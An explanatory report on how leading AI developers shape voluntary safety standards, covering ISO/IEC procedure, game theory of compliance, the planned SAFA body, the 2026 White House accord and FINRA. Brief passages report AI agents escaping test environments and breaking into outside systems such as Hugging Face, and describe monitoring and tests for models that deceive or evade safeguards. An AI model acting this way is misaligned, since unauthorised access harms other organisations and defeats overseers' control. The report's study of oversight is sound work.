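# How Leading AI Developers Shape Voluntary Safety Standards by Joining or Staying Out

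## What a voluntary safety standard is and who writes one

A standard is a document that sets out one way of doing something, so that many people can do it alike. Familiar examples include paper sizes, screw threads and the protocols that carry email. The usual definition, published by HZN, the Croatian national standards body, also requires that the writers reach the text by consensus and that a recognised body approve it. A standard is normally voluntary, meaning that no law obliges a company to follow it. European Union law defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". World Trade Organization rules make the same distinction and use a separate term, "technical regulation", for mandatory specifications, according to a handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022).

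A safety standard limits harm, often to people who neither make nor buy the product, at some cost to the firm that follows it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a standard might list the dangerous abilities a company should test for before it releases a model, or the test results that should stop the release. It matters most for the leading developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far ("frontier models"). These companies also have much of the knowledge needed to write a standard. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards authority of their own, provisionally named SAFA. People disagree about what a standard gains or loses when firms like these join the body that writes it, and what happens when they stay out.

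*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sorts AI standards by purpose. Some define terms, some set out how an organisation should manage a process such as risk assessment, some specify how to measure and test a product, and interface standards let one system connect to another. Fort found that the standards bodies had so far worked mainly on terminology and on AI in general. They had done much less on the safety of frontier models, although attention was beginning to move to risk management.

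### From proposal to ballot

A standards body is an organisation that writes standards by a set procedure. Procedures vary, but the AI Standards Hub, a British project, finds the same six stages in most of them. The joint rulebook of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is the clearest example because it gives every deadline and voting threshold. Both organisations' members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and companies have no vote.

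Work on a standard begins with a proposal, usually from a national body. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules, the countries that participate in the relevant committee have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also name experts to form a working group and write the draft. The experts serve in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of the country that appointed them, though many have an employer with a stake in the text.

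The committee then circulates the draft for comment for at least eight weeks. It must respond to every comment, and it revises and recirculates the draft until the chair judges that the participating countries have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Only opposition from an important part of the interests concerned counts, and the committee must have tried to take every party's view into account. Consensus does not require unanimity, so an objector has no veto, but does have a right to a hearing and can appeal. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection is serious enough to count as sustained.

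The draft then goes to a 12-week ballot of all national bodies, including those with no seat on the committee. ISO members show the draft to interested parties at home and base their vote on the comments they receive, so a company outside the working group can comment then. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if participating countries vote 20 to 10 in favour and 10 other countries all vote yes, the draft just passes, with 10 of 40 votes against. One more no from any country would defeat it. A company that wants to block a standard at this stage therefore has to persuade several national bodies. If the committee makes technical changes after the ballot, a final six-week vote follows under the same thresholds.

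A no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. That rule is sensible for a plug or a file format, but it suits a safety standard less well because the dispute is often about how much risk is acceptable. A country that disagrees with the level chosen has to object in technical terms.

At their default lengths, these votes and consultations take 38 weeks, not counting drafting. ISO and IEC cancel projects that have not reached the final ballot stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Fort considers this slowness a particular problem for AI and notes that committees typically revise standards only every five years, although they can start a revision at any time.

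### Standards without a committee

A specification can become standard across a market without anyone circulating a draft or having to answer comments on it. Researchers at Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, give Microsoft's operating system and Google's search algorithms as examples of *de facto* standards, which spread because a company with a large market share uses them. Competitors can adapt to such a standard or do without it. An AI developer's private testing routine could become a de facto standard if enough rivals copied it.

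Consortia, which companies or individuals join directly, fall between the formal bodies and the dominant firm. Businesses tend to prefer them because they work faster. A specification can move from one category to another. The USB-C connector began in an industry consortium, the USB Implementers Forum. The IEC then adopted it as an international standard, and the European Union later made it a legal requirement for phones and tablets from 2024 and for laptops from 2026.

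### The bodies that write AI, telecoms and web standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. According to ISO, it was created in 2017 and its secretariat is at ANSI. Countries vote on its standards, but outside organisations can hold "liaison" status. Liaisons include the European Commission, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded. Those in the top category can propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups.

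Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. National bodies vote there too, with weights that depend on population. According to iTeh's catalogue entry *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee's remit includes adopting suitable work from SC 42 and writing standards that support EU legislation. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards and 35 in development. The first standard written for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a quality management system for providers of AI that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as systems for hiring or law enforcement. The standard covers how these companies organise themselves and sets no limit on what a frontier model may be able to do. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to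 it from the beginning, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

JTC 21 has also faced a tension between consensus and speed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked it to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. A small group can finish a draft sooner, but fewer people then help write it.

In the United States, industry writes most standards, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and guidelines. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) classed as a technical government body without regulatory powers. The Department of Commerce asked CAISI to draw up guidelines on the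 security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and make voluntary testing agreements with developers. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with nearly the same tasks. Its current output includes a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

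People in the AI debate draw much of their experience from three other standards bodies. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 4G and 5G, and companies take part through regional telecoms standards organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's core protocols. Its participants are individuals, who decide by "rough consensus", meaning that a chair judges whether the group has dealt with the serious objections instead of counting votes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for the web. It also encourages consensus, but when its working groups vote, each member organisation typically has one vote, according to Clingendael. A large company can therefore vote in its own name at the W3C, while at ISO it has to work through a country.

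### Joining, signing and complying

A company can take part in a standard by joining the body that writes it, signing it, or putting it into practice. It can do any one of these without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

An engineer from an AI company might spend three years in an SC 42 working group, but the company would have no obligation to follow the resulting standard. A firm that never sent anyone to a meeting can buy the published document (ISO and IEC sell most of theirs, as Fort points out) and follow it in full. Neither firm signs anything, because an ISO standard has no signatories. Companies do sign pledges, codes and agreements. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI that provide for evaluations of their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security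 Testing*. Signing did not make the three companies members of a standards body, and it does not show whether a company later held back or changed a model because of what the evaluators found.

Abstention, or staying out, can mean not joining, not signing, or not complying. A statement that a developer "stayed out" of a standard means little unless it specifies which of these it means, and a membership list is poor evidence of who complies. The term is much narrower in the ISO and IEC rules, where a national body abstains by returning a ballot without voting yes or no. That ballot doesn't count toward the result, but it still fulfills the country's duty to take part.

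### Why a safety standard is harder to keep than a compatibility standard

Most of the famous successes among voluntary standards are compatibility standards, which let products work together. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why voluntary safety standards may not be as successful.

In this example, two firms must each choose between design A and design B for a radio signal. Each cell of the table gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's. The numbers are invented.

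| Compatibility | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Firm 1 prefers A and Firm 2 prefers B, perhaps because each holds patents on its favourite. Either design is stable once both firms have adopted it, because even the firm that prefers the other design would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0 if it left. But the firms still need a way to settle on one. If they choose independently, each randomizing so that the other has no reason to prefer A or B, Firm 1 picks A three times in five and Firm 2 picks A two times in five. They then match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each. A firm that argues for its own design in a committee and loses still gets 2, so it has good reason to attend, argue over the text, and follow the result even if nobody checks.

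Suppose the two firms now decide whether to comply with a safety standard, such as one that requires two months of testing before a launch.

| Safety | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm 2 complies, Firm 1 gets 3 by complying and 4 by staying out, because skipping the tests lets it sell its product two months earlier while still sharing in the public trust its rival has earned. If Firm 2 does not comply, Firm 1 gets 1 by complying and 2 by staying out. Firm 1 therefore does better by staying out in both cases, and the same is true of Firm 2. Both firms end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the first table a firm wants others to join it, but here it does best by staying out while others comply.

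If a firm that did not comply faced a penalty or lost a sale worth more than 1, complying would be the better choice whatever the other firm did. Law is one source of such a penalty. Repetition can also help. Suppose the firms face this choice again and again, and each will stop complying for good once it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheats then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Complying is worth it as long as a firm values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and companies mostly do their safety testing out of their rivals' sight.

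The second table is a simplification and may be wrong for particular firms. A developer might do better by complying, even if it is the only one, if its customers insist on a certificate or it fears that an accident at any firm would lead to harsh laws for all of them. The table also omits harm to the public, so the outcome that is best for both firms could still be too risky for everyone else.

Lessons from telecoms and web standards should be applied to AI safety standards with caution. A phone that does not follow the 3GPP specifications cannot connect to the network, but an AI model that has not undergone the safety tests in a standard works just as well for its user. Wide adoption of mobile and web standards is therefore weak evidence that developers would follow a safety standard. Lessons about how large firms influence a draft should apply better, since working groups, comments and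 consensus operate in much the same way whatever the subject. However, rivals in a compatibility dispute want different texts and so monitor one another, whereas all the firms drafting a safety standard may prefer the wording that is cheaper to comply with.

Some standards cover both safety and compatibility. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its aim as letting agents operate both securely and interoperably. If an agent had to identify itself securely before it could connect to other companies' systems, developers would adopt the security measure to gain that access. Telecoms and the web are a much better guide to this kind of standard than to one that covers only safety.

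## The 2026 dispute over a standards authority for frontier AI

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the leading American AI developers disagreed about whether their industry needed a common standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one. When their plan to run it jointly with the US government stalled, they began setting it up themselves as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to new government oversight. They then helped bring about a short voluntary accord that leaves each company in charge of its own safety controls. President Donald Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it at the White House on 29 September, five days after news of the plans for SAFA came out.

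### Hassabis's proposal and the White House drafts

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, according to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees US brokerage firms. The new body would test the most powerful systems before their public release. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that most of its money would probably come from industry, partly because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power.

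The government was already working on its own arrangement. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. The meeting resulted in a voluntary framework, which the administration did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Developers without access to the framework cannot follow it or object to it.

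The White House then considered going further and drafted an executive order to create an oversight body that government and industry would run together. In the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg called Trump and raised concerns about a national AI regulator. The call became public only in September, when Politico reported it. By then two options remained, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. One was a body like FINRA, funded by the firms it would oversee. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films.

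Constantin sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after companies talk to officials. The order of events fits this pattern but does not show that the call changed Trump's mind. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", and on the morning of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology. Given those views, he might have dropped the order without hearing from Zuckerberg.

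Accounts of why the order stalled differ in emphasis. The Chinese journalist Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since the public opposition may have strengthened doubts inside the administration. Both writers were summarising the same article, which relied on unnamed people, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

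Huang's general position is better documented. At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, he called warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Trump phoned him while he was on stage.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, is harder to classify as an opponent. Li names only Zuckerberg and Huang, and in mid-September Musk supported a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down AI development. That put him closer to the three companies behind SAFA, at least on pace.

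### Three companies go ahead without the government

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He also wanted AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing their systems. Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him about slowing down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body in private, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

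Opposition also came from a smaller competitor, the Canadian AI company Cohere. On 13 September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but he complained about who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would protect.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea. The companies were under pressure to show that they could control their models. During a safety test, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and code. A researcher who had just left Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher gave a similar warning.

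The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, gave the most detailed news about the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They intended to found it without government oversight, although they had originally wanted federal oversight. After the draft order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to Li. Congress was also moving slowly as the November midterm elections approached. SAFA therefore lacked a government role in good part because of the government itself, and the companies might have accepted one if it had been offered.

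OpenAI's work with Google and Anthropic on such a body is on the record. Nearly everything else known about SAFA's design, including its name, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, and the plan may have changed since.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA's planners wanted it to focus more on tests and audits than on general ethical principles. It would support outside testing before a developer releases a model, which could mean writing the test procedures, paying for the work or making sure that testers get enough access. The working group was also considering whether SAFA should test models itself, for both safety and capabilities.

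SAFA would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. These rules might cover several past cases, including the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. To work, a common rule would have to specify which events count, how soon a company must report them and who receives the report.

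Another task would be to turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices. For example, if companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, a standard could list the abilities, set a minimum time for expert testing, and require testers to try a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Companies that made the same promise would then mean roughly the same thing by it. These details are illustrative and not part of SAFA's reported plans.

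Finally, SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors. According to Jinrongjie, these would cover auditors of both models and laboratories. A model auditor might measure whether a system can help someone carry out a cyberattack, while a laboratory auditor might check whether security works as the company claims. SAFA could influence audits it did not run by deciding who was qualified to do them.

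### What the plan left undecided

The reports do not explain how SAFA would enforce its standards. FINRA can fine or expel a brokerage firm, but Stan notes that nobody had set out what powers SAFA would have. A company that failed an audit might lose its membership, have its failure made public or face no consequence.

SAFA's founders had also not yet decided who could become a member or on what terms. They did not expect Meta, or many developers of open-source models, to be part of the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This expectation concerned which models SAFA would evaluate and is not evidence that Meta had refused to join.

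SAFA would set the benchmarks for what counts as a frontier model, which would determine the developers it covers. A low threshold would bring in many smaller developers, while a high one might cover little beyond the founders' own products. According to Li, some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would have little say in its standards. A company might then have to meet requirements that its larger competitors had written without its input.

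The division of work with the government's own testers was also unsettled. CAISI already had agreements to test some developers' models before release. Some members of the SAFA working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted additional testing beyond what it did. Without an agreed division, a Google model might face two overlapping sets of tests, or each body might leave a difficult test to the other.

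The working group had been discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names under consideration for SAFA's leadership included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, whom the companies had reportedly approached about becoming chief executive
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state
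- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The group had considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list, so being listed is not evidence that a person supports SAFA.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already had a joint organisation for frontier AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum. SAFA was meant to be able to do more, including taking part directly in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by founding another organisation.

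### The White House accord of 29 September

The accord began at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, in the same week as the report about SAFA. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the idea came from their conversation, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support for the accord.

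Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting. According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), they described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, and two said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The sources are again anonymous, but two news organisations reported the story, so it is better supported than most of the details about SAFA.

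Six people signed for the companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Microsoft did not sign, but it had helped found the Frontier Model Forum and had agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate its models, so its absence does not amount to a general refusal to cooperate on safety. Nvidia signed, but it is mainly a chipmaker, and the accord's controls are for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much of the industry's conduct the accord covers.

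The document consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
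2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model escapes its test environment because the monitoring software missed a warning sign, the internal team should, under the accord, find the fault and have it corrected. If the team misses it, the external auditor has a chance to find it, and the board committee should then make sure it is fixed. This gives people outside the development team several chances to catch a mistake, but the reports go no further than the company's own board, and none of the four layers sets a risk level at which the company must hold back a model.

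The accord sets no penalties or deadlines, so a signatory that still had no external auditor a year later would not have missed one. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had already promised them. A signatory having a board safety committee in 2027 will therefore not be enough to show that the accord made a difference.

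Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text leaves open whether the four steps will later be written into law, and Zuckerberg told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei sounded more cautious, saying the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could take over some of SAFA's work, or the companies could use them to agree to found SAFA. A company could consistently sign the accord and join SAFA, and the two plans are compatible on at least one point. Under the accord, each signatory should have an external auditor, and SAFA would set the qualifications for auditors.

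Reports use two names for the same accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino and Stan call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Stan gives as the title of the text that Trump posted online. The date, the six companies and the four points match under both names, as does much of the wording, including the passage about models that hack into other systems.

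On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). This order is separate from the one on an oversight body that the White House had drafted earlier.

### Where the two initiatives stand

When the accord was signed, Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), along with two other officials. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies,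 according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

The force looks like the oversight Trump had promised, but it is unclear whether it replaces the committee of ten. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. It therefore cannot itself make a company appoint an auditor or hand over a report, though the agencies its leaders run have legal powers in their own fields.

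When the six companies signed the accord, SAFA was still only a plan, with no chief executive and no settled membership. Its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but in early October it was unclear whether the accord would replace it. A government body appeared to be responsible for the accord, but coverage of the accord's first week does not show which signatories already had all four layers in place.

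| Company | SAFA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned founder; Hassabis proposed the original idea | Signed |
| OpenAI | Planned founder; publicly confirmed the joint work | Signed |
| Anthropic | Planned founder | Signed |
| Meta | Not expected in the first round of evaluations; membership undecided | Signed; Zuckerberg drafted the text |
| xAI | No reported role | Signed |
| Nvidia | No reported role; Huang opposed the earlier plan for a public-private body | Signed; Huang gathered support and helped shape the text |
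| Microsoft | No reported role | Attended the lunch but did not sign |
| Amazon | No reported role | Attended the lunch but did not sign |

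## The case for standards led by the developers themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want the people who build frontier models to do much of the work of writing safety standards for them. The argument is that developers know the systems best, can revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a law, and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. A rule that covered every leading developer would also let each be careful without falling behind the others. But the companies' own texts also give government a large role, and SAFA has no government oversight, so it is less than any of the three asked for.

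### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write the test procedures and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests related to national security.

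The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model, open or closed and from any country, that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep their systems secure and pay for enough safety research. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

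A Frontier Lab would then voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the procedure had proved reliable, developers could release a frontier model in the US only if it passed. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger becomes serious enough.

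Starting with a voluntary stage lets testers find a faulty test before it keeps a safe product off the market. However, Hassabis gives no date or measure of reliability that would end this stage, so a company that preferred it could prolong it by continuing to find faults in the tests. The phrase "up to 30 days" is also loose, since a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would arguably have complied.

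Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's Nadella were among those who praised Hassabis' idea for an AI standards body. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

### The arguments for developer-led standards

Developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out. A company's engineers know how they trained a model, have worked with its earlier versions, and can remove its safeguards to see what it does without them. A test written without this knowledge might measure the wrong ability. Hassabis therefore wants the body to consult the labs on its first tests. He also wants it to become expert enough to write its own tests that the labs have not seen, because a developer that knows the questions can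 train its model to answer them.

Speed is a strong argument for developer-led standards. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months and replacing those that have become too easy. ISO committees must review a standard at least every five years, and may then leave the text unchanged. Hassabis's body would update its tests about 20 times in that period. In mid-September, Congress also had only a slim chance of passing any AI bill before the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But the body could loosen a test as quickly as it could tighten one, perhaps just before a founder's launch.

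Companies may also be more willing to follow a rule they helped write, since they will already have checked that it is practical. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that cooperation gives each lab a stake in the others' commitment to safety. Hassabis relies partly on prestige, expecting companies to want the title of Frontier Lab. But a rule can also become popular because it requires very little, so wide adoption means more when the rule is demanding.

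Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping each other on safety. Supporters could add the nuclear industry, whose operators inspect one another's plants. Both industries also answer to a government regulator that can shut them down, so neither is a precedent for SAFA as planned.

The argument about the disadvantages of caution comes mainly from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". By September he had decided this was not enough, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He now wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Similarly, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI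 safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

A common rule is meant to get rivals out of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but an agreement alone does not remove the temptation to cheat. Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and in October it announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had such access. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November.

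Amodei does not think that industry standards are enough. In June he called for binding regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing and the power to block a model's release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted an agency to have that power from the start, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests. OpenAI wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

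### How FINRA works

Hassabis chose FINRA as his model because it combines industry money and expertise with public supervision. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, licenses the people who sell securities and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

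FINRA's power begins with compulsory membership. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and for ordinary brokers FINRA is the only one. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. A large broker that withheld its fees in protest would risk losing its right to do business. Member firms elect some of the board's governors, but FINRA's by-laws require more governors from the public than from the industry.

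When FINRA wants a new rule, it drafts the text, often after asking members for comments, and files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal so that anyone can object, then approves it if it finds the rule consistent with the Act and rejects it otherwise. This can take up to 240 days from publication, although some changes, such as those to fees, can take effect on filing. The SEC can also amend or delete an existing rule on its own initiative.

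Discipline follows a similar path. Suppose FINRA's examiners find a broker trading in customers' accounts just to earn commissions. FINRA's enforcement staff can file a complaint, and if the broker does not settle, a panel hears the case. The panel is usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. It can fine, suspend or expel the broker. The broker can appeal to a FINRA committee, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

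Most of these parts depend on a law or on the SEC, and SAFA would have neither behind it.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary, on terms still undecided |
| Money | Compulsory fees | No law would make a company pay |
| Board | More public than industry governors | No reported rule on who gets seats |
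| New rules | Public comment and SEC approval | No outside approval |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Powers undecided |
| Appeals | SEC, then a federal court | No reported route |

SAFA could copy some of this by contract. Its founders could give outsiders a majority on the board, publish drafts for comment, and sign agreements that let an independent panel fine them. But they could not make membership compulsory. A developer facing a heavy fine could resign and go on selling its models, so the largest penalty SAFA could count on would be roughly what the company would lose in reputation and customers by leaving.

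FINRA's procedure would not entirely suit AI tests. If a supervisor took 240 days to approve each change, it could still be considering one set of tests when the next two quarterly updates were due. A federally supervised AI body would probably have to submit its main rules for approval but be free to change individual tests. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked.

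### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded in 2023. Felstead lists its members in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes Meta, whose chief executive opposed a new regulator, but not xAI. Chris Meserole, who had worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, became the Forum's first executive director in October 2023.

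The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats and weaknesses in frontier models. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot tell how often one company has warned another, or whether a warning has changed anything.

The Forum has also published guidance, including a 2024 brief on early best practices for safety evaluations and a 2025 report on assessing dangerous capabilities. They give developers a shared vocabulary and describe methods that several companies use. They are not a common standard in the strict sense, because each company still decides how much risk is too much and what to do when a model exceeds that level. The Forum does not certify models or punish members.

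Felstead thinks a body like this suits high-level principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing, but that companies can go further by dealing with each other directly. They could test each other's models, share computing power for safety work or make binding commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025.

The Forum's record only modestly supports the case for developer-led standards. Six rivals have cooperated for years, but mostly on matters that leave each free to release what it likes.

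### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards more generally, arguing that voluntary standards can govern AI better than traditional regulation. They do not claim that standards are ideal, because an ideal system would be expert, democratic, quick and cheap to enforce, and these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with regulation as it exists, such as the EU's AI Act and recent state laws. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it a "nirvana" fallacy to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal.

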